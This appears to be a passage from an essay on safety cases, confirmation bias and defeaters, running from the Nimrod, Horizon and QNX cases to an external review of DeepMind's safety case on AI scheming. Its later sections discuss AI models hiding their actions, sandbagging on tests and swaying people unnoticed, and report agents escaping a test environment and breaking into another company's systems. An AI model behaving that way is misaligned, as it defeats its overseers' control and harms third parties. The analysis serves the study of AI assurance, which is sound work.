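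Chris Hobbs, a safety engineer at the software company BlackBerry QNX, gives an example of compliance for its own sake in *Paint the Iceberg Yellow*, an interview on the Embedded podcast. Safety standards called for a technique that his company considered useless, and for years the company explained this to its assessors. It eventually hired some students to carry out the technique, just to meet the requirement.

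Rae and Alexander present the seven conditions as cautious hypotheses. They studied only disasters, and they believe the same conditions prevail in many, if not most, organisations with safety-critical systems. Finding several of them at the agency would therefore be a reason to examine its reviews more closely, but not proof that the reviews are blind.

They propose studying ordinary work as well, by counting how often safety activities lead to a real change in design or operation. The agency could do this with its own records. If each of its last 20 reviews had a 10% chance of uncovering something that required a change, the chance of all 20 finding nothing would be only about 12%. A record of 20 reviews and no changes would suggest either an unusually good process or reviews that don't find much.

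### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a type of surveillance aircraft that had been flying for more than 30 years, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who investigated for the government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that leaking fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe in a compartment without fire protection. The aircraft had a safety case, but he believed a competent one would have prevented the loss.

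BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had done most of the work on the Nimrod safety case. The customer was a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that at a meeting in 2004 BAE's representatives implied that the job was complete and deliberately kept quiet about how much was unfinished. The project team and QinetiQ accepted the work without checking it properly.

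Rae and Alexander quote Haddon-Cave's explanation that the people who produced the Nimrod safety case "embarked on the process believing the Nimrod type was safe". The case's stated purpose was to document the "high level of corporate confidence" in the aircraft. Like many safety cases for equipment already in service, it was written when a serious finding would have been expensive and embarrassing.

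The case fits more than one category. On Haddon-Cave's account, BAE's representatives dishonestly concealed something they knew. The ministry's team seems to have been sincerely reassured by work from which it had learned very little. The hazard log marked hazards that nobody had dealt with as "open", so anyone who read it carefully could have seen that they were unresolved.

A rule that nobody may sign while hazards are open would have stopped that approval. But such a rule also pressures people to mark hazards as closed without resolving them. After foam caused record damage on an earlier shuttle flight, NASA opened a hazard report and then closed it as an "accepted risk".

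Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to remind authors what they should be looking for. Rae and Alexander think renaming an established practice would cause confusion, but agree with him that the purpose people have in mind affects what they find.

### Horizon and the Ismay report

The Post Office introduced its Horizon accounting system in British branches from 1999. If Horizon showed more money than there was in the till, the Post Office generally held the subpostmaster, who ran the branch as a business, responsible for the difference. Bugs had caused some of these shortfalls. Oskrochi and colleagues list Horizon among software failures that went unrecognised for years. They put the number of convicted subpostmasters at more than 700 and the delay in recognising the failure at 20 years.

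In 2010, as subpostmasters and journalists questioned Horizon, the Post Office's managing director, David Smith, asked Rod Ismay, the head of product and branch accounting, for a report on the system. Ismay's report, dated August, set out why the Post Office could trust Horizon, citing controls such as tamper-proof logs and a supposed absence of "backdoors" through which outsiders could alter a branch's accounts. Ismay also warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any independent review in court, and that if it appeared to doubt its own system, this could halt its prosecutions and raise questions about past convictions.

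Ismay told the public inquiry in 2023 that his brief had been to give the reasons for confidence in Horizon, not to weigh them against the reasons for doubt. A report with that brief would have read much the same whether Horizon worked or not, so *q* in the table above was close to 100%. This may not count as probative blindness by Rae and Alexander's criteria, because Ismay says nobody meant the report as a test. But a manager who read it later without knowing the brief could easily mistake it for the result of an investigation.

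The warning about disclosure is an extreme case of the seventh condition. The Post Office had prosecuted people based on Horizon's figures, so each conviction gave it more to lose from learning that the figures could be wrong.

Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. It deals mainly with the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation, but he was also satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. Yet the Post Office maintained throughout that version's life that Horizon's data were always accurate. His finding covers both dishonesty and failure to recognise the problem.

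An organisation that can explain away two decades of complaints about a malfunction will probably find it even easier to explain away complaints about a process that runs as designed.

### Whether a case for safety invites bias

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson argues that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is safe, and will tend to overlook or explain away contrary evidence. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and believe evidence for what one already thinks. She would rather have them try to show that the system is unsafe, as in a hazard analysis.

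In the Embedded interview, Hobbs describes a game he uses to demonstrate the bias. He shows people the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and asks them to discover the rule by suggesting further numbers. They try 12, 14 and 16, hear that these fit, and announce that the rule is even numbers. When told it isn't, they try 18, 20 and 22. Some carry on into the forties before somebody suggests 137, which also fits. The rule is that each number must be larger than the one before. People could find this out quickly by suggesting a number they expect to fail, but few do.

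The notation used to write a safety case may make confirmation bias worse. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the notation affects the structure of the argument. Hobbs's later paper, *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (2019), cites it as "some evidence" that Goal Structuring Notation leads to confirmation bias, because the author sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. But the notation may not be the main cause, since authors who use the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation or ordinary prose also usually start from the claim that the system is safe.

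QNX makes an operating system for cars, trains and medical devices. Between 2010 and 2016 it prepared six assurance cases for the system, and each satisfied the auditors. For the next one, in 2018, it asked its engineers to record every reason they could think of why the system might not be safe, and then tried to eliminate those reasons. This revealed more than 20 problems that everyone had missed. The company couldn't fix all of them immediately, so it sent the certification body 13 formal requests for more time.

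One of the problems concerned a rule that programmers must publish the results of an automated check whenever they submit code for review. In earlier years, QNX had asked whether people followed the rule, and the programmers' answers and a spot check both indicated that they did. When QNX instead asked whether anyone could think of an occasion when they hadn't, some programmers said they had been uneasy for a while. They always published the results when they first submitted code, but not always when they resubmitted it after changes, and this had never seemed serious enough to report.

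This is a company's account of its own work, with no comparison group, and a seventh careful look might have found new problems whatever the question. But the programmers already knew about this problem, so the change of question is a convincing explanation for why it came up. The agency could also change its question. Caseworkers will truthfully say yes if asked whether they apply the income rule correctly, but one of them might mention the supermarket worker if asked whether they remember anyone who lost a payment although nobody had made a mistake.

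Defenders of safety cases reply that a proper case already includes a hazard analysis and independent challenge, so Leveson is describing bad practice. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* similarly argues that the remedy is better practice rather than a new notation. It says that people who treat a safety case as paperwork tend to write it after the fact, which makes it prone to confirmation bias.

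In a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, one participant offered a counterexample from his own work. An inquiry into a rail accident had recommended an emergency door release for passenger trains, and he set out to write a safety case for one. The evidence showed that the device would increase the risk to passengers, so he couldn't support his original claim. He added that someone could ignore such evidence, but a dishonest engineer can just as easily ignore a bad test result under prescriptive rules. Another participant argued that assessors read much the same documents whether or not anyone calls them a safety case, so any bias should be the same either way.

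The door release shows that an author can change his mind, but not how often authors do. The point about assessors is sensible but doesn't fully answer Leveson's objection, which concerns the author. If the author never looked for a danger, even an unbiased assessor may find no trace of it in the documents. The general defence is also weak in one respect, because if every misleading safety case counts as improper, no failure could count against the method. The Nimrod had a hazard log and an independent adviser, but neither helped because the adviser didn't insist on answers about the hazards in the log.

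### Normalisation of deviance at AI developers

Barkett and colleagues extend this kind of argument to the companies that build the most capable AI models. They believe such a company could complete all its safety processes and still drift towards disaster. They identify four mechanisms by which this could happen and illustrate them with three accidents.

| Mechanism | Example from an accident | Claim about AI developers |
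|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's launch schedule had slipped, and engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe | Competition between companies and between countries makes safety work look like delay |
| False assurance from past success | Each shuttle flight that returned made the next approval easier | Companies treat good test scores and quiet releases as evidence of safety |
| Structural secrecy, where an organisation's own divisions stop information from reaching those who need it | At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators handled small faults informally and didn't report them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release |
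| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX for the regulator | Companies write, run and enforce their own safety policies |

The last row is the most persuasive, because anyone can check who writes a company's safety policy. The other rows depend on what happens inside companies, and the evidence for them is thinner. The paper cites four works for the claim that people who urge caution at AI companies now carry the burden of proof, as their counterparts did at NASA. Three of these works, including a mathematical model of an arms race, date from 2014 to 2018, so they can't document how today's companies make decisions.

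Barkett and colleagues also cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that the containment failed, but showing normalisation of deviance would require records of earlier warning signs and of how people at OpenAI came to accept them.

The choice of cases is a more basic problem. The three accidents were chosen because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and organisations that worked under the same pressures without an accident don't appear. Suppose each of the four mechanisms were present in half of all large technical organisations, independently of the others. About 94% of organisations would then have at least one, and if three were picked at random, there would be an 82% chance that all three had at least one, even if the mechanisms had nothing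 to do with accidents.

The paper also cites a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in all five industries it covered, including aviation and nuclear power. Barkett and colleagues take this as a sign that the dynamics are part of how organisations manage risk under competition. They may be right, but the more common the dynamics are, the less they help to identify which organisation is heading for a disaster.

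They write that their cases establish "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure", and admit that they have no conclusive proof. They also acknowledge that AI companies employ large safety teams and discuss these risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have repeatedly rewritten their safety policies, which is consistent with drift but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions.

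To tell learning from drift, they suggest looking at when and how companies revise their safety policies. A company that is learning should revise its policies in response to new information about risk, while the revisions of one that is drifting should become more permissive and follow events such as a rival's release. This would be fairly easy to study because the policies are published. However, a major release often brings new safety findings and new competition at once, so separating their effects would probably take a great many revisions.

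## Testing a safety case against its own assumptions

QNX found its overlooked problems by asking engineers for reasons to doubt the system. An organisation can build the same question into the safety case by having whoever writes a claim also write down what would make it false. Engineers call such an entry a defeater. It records a reason to doubt a claim, or the evidence or reasoning behind it, and the case is unfinished until someone has dealt with each defeater.

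### Two kinds of doubt

The benefits agency claims that caseworkers catch at least 80% of the model's wrongful recommendations to stop a payment. Its evidence is the exercise in which they found 80 of the 100 errors that managers had planted. Suppose an auditor reviews last month's stopped payments and finds that caseworkers approved most of the model's wrongful recommendations. Her finding contradicts the claim, so it is a rebutting defeater.

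Now suppose she finds only that caseworkers knew about the exercise and spent twice as long as usual on each file. This is an undercutting defeater, because it breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. The claim may still be true, but the exercise no longer gives much reason to believe it. Richard Hawkins's *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* compares undercutting to an attack on Toulmin's warrant, the rule that leads from the data to the conclusion.

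The agency can support an undercut claim with better evidence, but it has to change a false claim or the process. A defeater can also be wrong. If the auditor misread the time sheets, someone records the mistake and the doubt no longer applies. Hawkins would keep that record so that later readers know somebody considered the problem.

### Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) made the search for defeaters a required part of an assurance case, much as safety engineering requires a search for hazards. Rushby already wanted each reasoning step to be deductive, which usually means adding a side claim, such as that the engineers have found all the hazards. While a step is unfinished, its author can enter a side claim that amounts to "something missing here". This claim has no support, so the gap stays visible.

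Evidence must also fit a claim better than it fits the claim's opposite. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, which engineers use to judge whether software has passed a test. The evidence that the oracle is sound is that it worked well on the previous version of the system. This seems fairly strong unless the requirements have changed since then. If they have, the oracle would have done just as well on the old version whether or not it can judge the new requirements, so its past performance is no evidence that it can.

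One measure of this difference, which Bloomfield and Rushby take from the philosophy of science, is

[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)]

Here P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(*e* | not *c*) is its probability if the claim is false. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence for the claim, around 0 for useless evidence, and negative for evidence against it.

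Suppose caseworkers who really catch 80% of errors would pass the agency's exercise 90% of the time, and those who catch fewer would pass 60% of the time because planted errors are easy to spot. A pass then scores (0.9 − 0.6) / (0.9 + 0.6), or 0.2. If a harder test cut the second group's pass rate to 10% and left the first group's unchanged, the score would be 0.8. These numbers are guesses, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against assigning any. They think "low", "medium" and "high" are usually enough to expose weak evidence.

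By one standard, an assurance case is finished when its authors have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Small doubts may remain if someone has examined and accepted them. A reviewer can check the first condition by going through the list of doubts, but the second is as hard to establish as a claim to have found every hazard.

One way to look harder for doubts is to write a counter-case, a full assurance case for the opposite of the claim. Somebody then has the job of arguing for the other side, which people tend to do more thoroughly than they list objections to their own work.

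### The case against the caseworkers

The agency's claim needs more precise wording before anyone can argue against it. The agency should define "wrongful" according to the law and the purpose of the benefit, and specify that caseworkers work at their normal pace. The counter-case might then read as follows.

1. In ordinary work, caseworkers catch fewer than 80% of wrongful recommendations. This follows from claims 2 and 3.
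2. More than a fifth of wrongful recommendations come from a wage record or a rule that the caseworker relies on as well. Evidence: a comparison of old wage records with employers' current payrolls, and a count of stops in months with two paydays.
3. Caseworkers catch almost none of these, and they miss some of the others. Evidence: they see the same records as the model, the manual tells them to follow the rule, and they missed 20 of the 100 planted errors.

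If caseworkers can't catch a fifth of the errors, they can catch at most 80%. In the earlier example with outdated wage records, the real catch rate was only 48%.

The agency's managers could reply that outdated records are much rarer than this, or that caseworkers often ring the employer. Both replies are reasonable, but only data can show whether they are true. Counting the stops in months with two paydays would take an analyst a few days, so the agency should start there.

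In the decisive test, which takes longer, a benefits lawyer takes a random sample of the model's recommendations to stop payments last quarter and decides each case again, using current information, until she has found 100 wrongful recommendations. She then checks how many of the 100 the caseworkers caught. The caseworkers handled these files before anyone planned the test, so they can't have tried harder than usual. The agency restores any payment she finds was wrongly stopped.

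The director should agree in advance what each result would mean.

| Wrongful recommendations caught, out of 100 | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 87 or more | The claim of 80% stands |
| 69 to 86 | The agency withdraws the claim and may state only the lower rate that the result supports |
| 68 or fewer | The agency also withdraws its claim that at most 100 people a year are left without their payment, and stops using the process until it has fixed the cause |

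The first threshold is above 80 because chance affects the result. If the true rate were exactly 80%, caseworkers would have about a 5% chance of catching 87 or more. If it were 90%, they would reach 87 about 88% of the time, so a good process would usually pass. By this standard, the original exercise did not support the claim, even ignoring how easy the planted errors were.

The second threshold comes from the limit of 100 people. With 1,000 wrongful recommendations a year, and appeals restoring three-quarters of the payments caseworkers fail to save, the agency needs a true catch rate of at least 60% to stay within that limit. A result of 69 is just high enough to be fairly confident that the true rate meets this threshold. The calculation is generous to the agency because it uses the agency's own figure for appeals.

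The agency's case assumes that one recommended stop in ten is wrongful, so the lawyer should need to review about 1,000 files to find 100 errors. If she finds 100 after 500 files, the model makes errors twice as often as the agency assumed, and that assumption fails too. At two hours a file, reviewing 1,000 files would take her more than a year. This is a lot of money to spend on testing one claim, but the agency relies partly on that claim to stop 10,000 payments a year.

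Agreeing on the table beforehand matters because a director who sees a result of 68 may otherwise decide that the lawyer was too strict, much as the Deepwater Horizon crew found a reason to discount their pressure readings.

### Lists of doubts and cards for recording them

Someone who invents defeaters from scratch will probably come up with the same few each time. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts published examples from 20 years of literature into seven types. Most of its illustrations concern small drones. The last column of the table adds equivalents for the invented agency.

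| Type of defeater | Drone example | Benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The battery has never had a fault, so it is healthy | Nobody has complained, so the decisions are right |
| Context | Strong wind drains the battery faster than expected | The caseload doubles and caseworkers stop opening files |
| Validity of evidence | Wind tests left out turbulence | The exercise left out errors that managers don't recognise |
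| Requirements | The interference detector is not sensitive enough | The rule counts income by calendar month |
| Structure | One electrical fault causes several failures | The model and the caseworker use the same old wage record |
| Adversary | Someone jams the radio link | Someone submits false wage reports |
| Uncertainty | Something unforeseen confuses the obstacle detector | An employer starts a kind of pay cycle that the agency has never seen |

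The list is useful for the agency because it includes incorrect requirements, such as the income rule, and shared causes.

But the evidence behind the list is thin. Gohar and colleagues found only six safety arguments with recorded defeaters, in 10 papers, and some of the material came from their own work on drones. Many other papers presented part of an assurance case without mentioning defeaters. Companies rarely publish their cases, so it is hard to know whether they record more doubts internally. The seven types also overlap, and Gohar and colleagues warn that people who rely on fixed categories may stop looking for anything new.

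*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) examines how people record doubts about a safety case, known as defeaters. It reviews 46 papers and identifies 16 things that the records often lack, such as who raised a doubt, why somebody dismissed it, and what should prompt people to reconsider it. It also says that several published defeaters are too vague to be useful and amount to "Unless it doesn't work."

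The proposed remedy is a one-page card with fields for what, why, who, when, where and how. On a card for the four-weekly pay rule, the agency would name the claim about caseworkers, give months with two paydays as the trigger, and note that only policy staff can change the rule. If the analyst who found the problem left, her successor could still understand it from the card.

Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on a drone's collision-avoidance system and on a circuit made of DNA. The drone's safety argument depended on the assumption that combining several sensors would make detection more reliable. Filling in the card showed that badly calibrated sensors can reinforce one another's mistakes. But a well-organised card can still contain a weak argument. The drone card lists delays of more than 1.5 seconds as violating a two-second limit, which a reviewer would want explained.

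Gohar and colleagues concede that thorough cards take a lot of time. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which an organisation records many minor doubts, answers them all, and leaves out the serious ones. An auditor who counted cards at the agency might be impressed by 40 answered doubts about lost letters. Nobody has yet tested whether people who use either the list or the cards find more serious problems than people who don't.

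### The review of DeepMind's safety case

The best public example of outsiders challenging an AI safety case concerns one that Google DeepMind published in May 2025. It addresses scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Its top claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used inside the company, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if its aims differed from its developers'.

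The argument has two parts. First, a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, meaning the ability to act without its overseers noticing. The other is basic situational awareness, meaning the ability to know what it is and where it is running, and to use that knowledge. Second, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks these abilities, according to five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness.

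*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers applied Assurance 2.0 to this argument. The reviewers each worked about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in all. Each first read the safety case alone, to avoid adopting the others' opinions. They then tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy, as Leveson recommends. Bloomfield, a co-author, helped to devise Assurance 2.0, so the review is partly a demonstration of the method by someone who already believed in it.

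The reviewers praised DeepMind for stating its argument unusually clearly, listing some defeaters itself and publishing its tests. Their first problem was working out what the claim covered. DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it roughly as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. "Internal deployment" might mean use within DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

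The safety case also had no model of the system, and didn't make clear whether it covered only the language model or also the tools, memory, monitoring software and people around it. The reviewers drew their own diagram, with 11 components, and found that DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. This is the same boundary problem as at the benefits agency. A language model that lacks some knowledge in a test may get it from the surrounding software in daily use.

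### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

DeepMind justifies requiring such a high level of stealth by comparing models with employees. It argues that if people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do, the same should hold for a model under similar oversight. DeepMind cites "threat modelling and examples" for the claim about people, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph saying that oversight of employees has worked in the past.

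The reviewers answered with two accidents. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and, by the reviewers' figure, cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 Knight Capital, an American trading firm, installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases someone with the right access made a change without having to hide anything, and the ordinary controls failed to stop it.

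CrowdStrike is a good rebutting defeater for the claim as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker one because its loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm and they mention no casualties. DeepMind could reply that both were accidents, while its argument concerns deliberate sabotage. That reply would be fair if the top claim were limited to scheming, but the claim is that the model could not cause severe harm at all. And if one accepted change can do that much damage by accident, it is hard to see why a saboteur would need exceptional stealth.

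### Oversight and ordinary mistakes

The reviewers wrote three counter-cases, one of them against the reliance on human oversight. DeepMind does not say who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can step in, or who has the authority to switch the model off. A model can also work faster than an employee, produce more than anyone can read, and run as many copies that all make the same mistake. The people checking its work are subject to automation bias, fatigue and time pressure. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without the people noticing.

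Another counter-case is that nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness check much the same ability, so they provide far less evidence than 11 separate tests would. DeepMind also did not rule out that the model deliberately underperformed on the tests, which is known as sandbagging. The reviewers judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model couldn't do these particular tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks the abilities in real use.

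The last counter-case is that DeepMind offers evidence only about the product. Test results for one version do not apply to the next unless the company controls changes carefully, and no test of a model shows whether managers will keep paying for oversight when it slows the work.

The most important finding about routine failures is that a model could cause severe harm through ordinary unreliability, without being misaligned. A coding assistant might make a plausible change that passes review and later causes a large outage. Staff might also hand over more and more work to a model that usually does it well, until nobody understands the result well enough to notice a problem. The reviewers consider this second route highly plausible without strong oversight. Neither route requires stealth or situational awareness, so both dangers would remain even if DeepMind's tests were entirely correct.

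### What the review can and cannot settle

The reviewers worked from published documents and had no access to any hazard log, risk assessment or detailed description of oversight that DeepMind may keep internally. Many of the gaps they list are therefore gaps in what DeepMind published, which its internal documents may fill. The reviewers also could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, which is harsh if it was meant as research.

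Two reviewers weighed the evidence with confirmation theory, the approach behind the formula above. It made them examine the tests from different angles, but they found the results "not directly useful" because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped too much. They still suggest trying it if there is time. This is a useful admission because the team favours Assurance 2.0, and stricter weighing of evidence is one of that method's main ideas.

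DeepMind had a small part in the review. Before the project began, the company explained what it meant by the top claim. Barrett and colleagues understood that DeepMind had worded the claim broadly on purpose, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. DeepMind could also comment on a draft near the end of the project, but the paper records no reply to the criticisms.

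The review also came out long after the period the safety case was meant to cover. DeepMind intended its argument to apply to the model's immediate successors for about four months, but the review was published on 27 April 2026, almost a year after the safety case. The reviewers say that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before spending more time on it.

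Speed would matter even more if companies needed a safety case to continue training. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training, the training of the most capable models, continues. Requiring a case that early makes sense because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during a test, and a case written only for a product release might have come too late. But the requirement's value depends on which failures the case has to cover. A developer could argue convincingly that its model can't scheme and leave out the coding assistant's plausible mistake, or the engineers who no longer understand their own software, so a requirement meant to catch these routine failures would have to name them.

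### Whether challenge makes systems safer

Hawkins's method for writing better safety cases has six stages. The author develops one level of the argument, looks for challenges to it, chooses a response to each, and carries these out before going down to the next level. Independent reviewers then examine the case, and the organisation keeps it up to date while the system is in use. The author can respond to a challenge in five ways: showing that it is mistaken, changing the system or the argument, giving reasons for confidence in a doubtful item, adding an argument about how people will operate the system, or monitoring for the problem.

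The author's example is an insulin pump. The first draft of its safety case covers three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. When he looks for challenges to the draft, he finds from experience with earlier pumps that some patients are allergic to the materials. He adds allergic reactions as a fourth hazard and includes a way for users to report new ones. Another challenge is that users might modify the pump, which he answers with tests showing that it is tamper-proof.

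The method's main advantage is that it can find problems while the pump is only a design and an engineer can still choose another material. It also makes authors challenge their own work, which should reduce confirmation bias but can't remove it. Somebody spotted the allergy risk because they knew about earlier pumps. As with STPA, the agency would find the problem with its pay rule this way only if someone involved knew about four-weekly pay. The pump is a simplified example written to illustrate the method. Hawkins leaves trials on complex systems and trials by independent developers to future work.

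It remains unclear whether safety cases make systems safer. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found little serious research on whether safety cases are worth their cost. The main review of their effectiveness relied on existing literature and on interviews in which people described their own work. Habli and colleagues call the published reports of successful projects little more than detailed anecdotes. All three work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the method, so they had no obvious reason to play down its success.

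Better evidence on whether safety cases work is hard to get. Companies seldom share their safety cases, and no manager will pay to assure the same system twice so that researchers can compare the results. Serious accidents are rare in many of the industries that use safety cases, so even a large improvement might take years to detect. The same problems affect research on most other safety work, and the lack of evidence for safety cases doesn't show that they fail.

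Habli and colleagues would therefore ask whether safety cases do better than the alternatives, such as detailed rules for a particular industry. A safety case always costs money, which may come from other safety work. They want researchers to watch how engineers write safety cases and test rival explanations of how this affects a project, including unflattering ones. For example, writing the argument might help engineers understand their system, or it might only convince them that they understand it.

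The work since then has mostly shown that people can find doubts when they look for them. The DeepMind reviewers found many, but neither their review nor QNX's exercise had a comparison group or measured whether it reduced harm. A modest experiment could test whether writing a counter-case helps people find flaws. Researchers could give 20 teams the same safety case, with a dozen known flaws, ask half of them to write a counter-case and the other half to review the safety case as usual, and compare the flaws found per hour of work. This would not prove that counter-cases prevent accidents, but if they didn't help people find flaws, there would be little reason to write them.

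Challenging a safety case further has drawbacks besides the time it takes. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that excessive caution leads authors to collect unnecessary evidence "just in case", and may even lead to the rejection of good systems. At the agency, delaying a better model would mean another few months of the old model's mistakes. It makes sense to start with the claims that the rest of the case depends on most. The catch rate is one of these, because if it came in below 69, the agency's limit of 100 people would no longer hold either.

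Barrett and colleagues point out that DeepMind received this criticism because it had published its safety case, and that a developer that published nothing would have avoided it. They tried to be constructive because companies that expect only embarrassment from openness may stop publishing, which would hurt everyone else.
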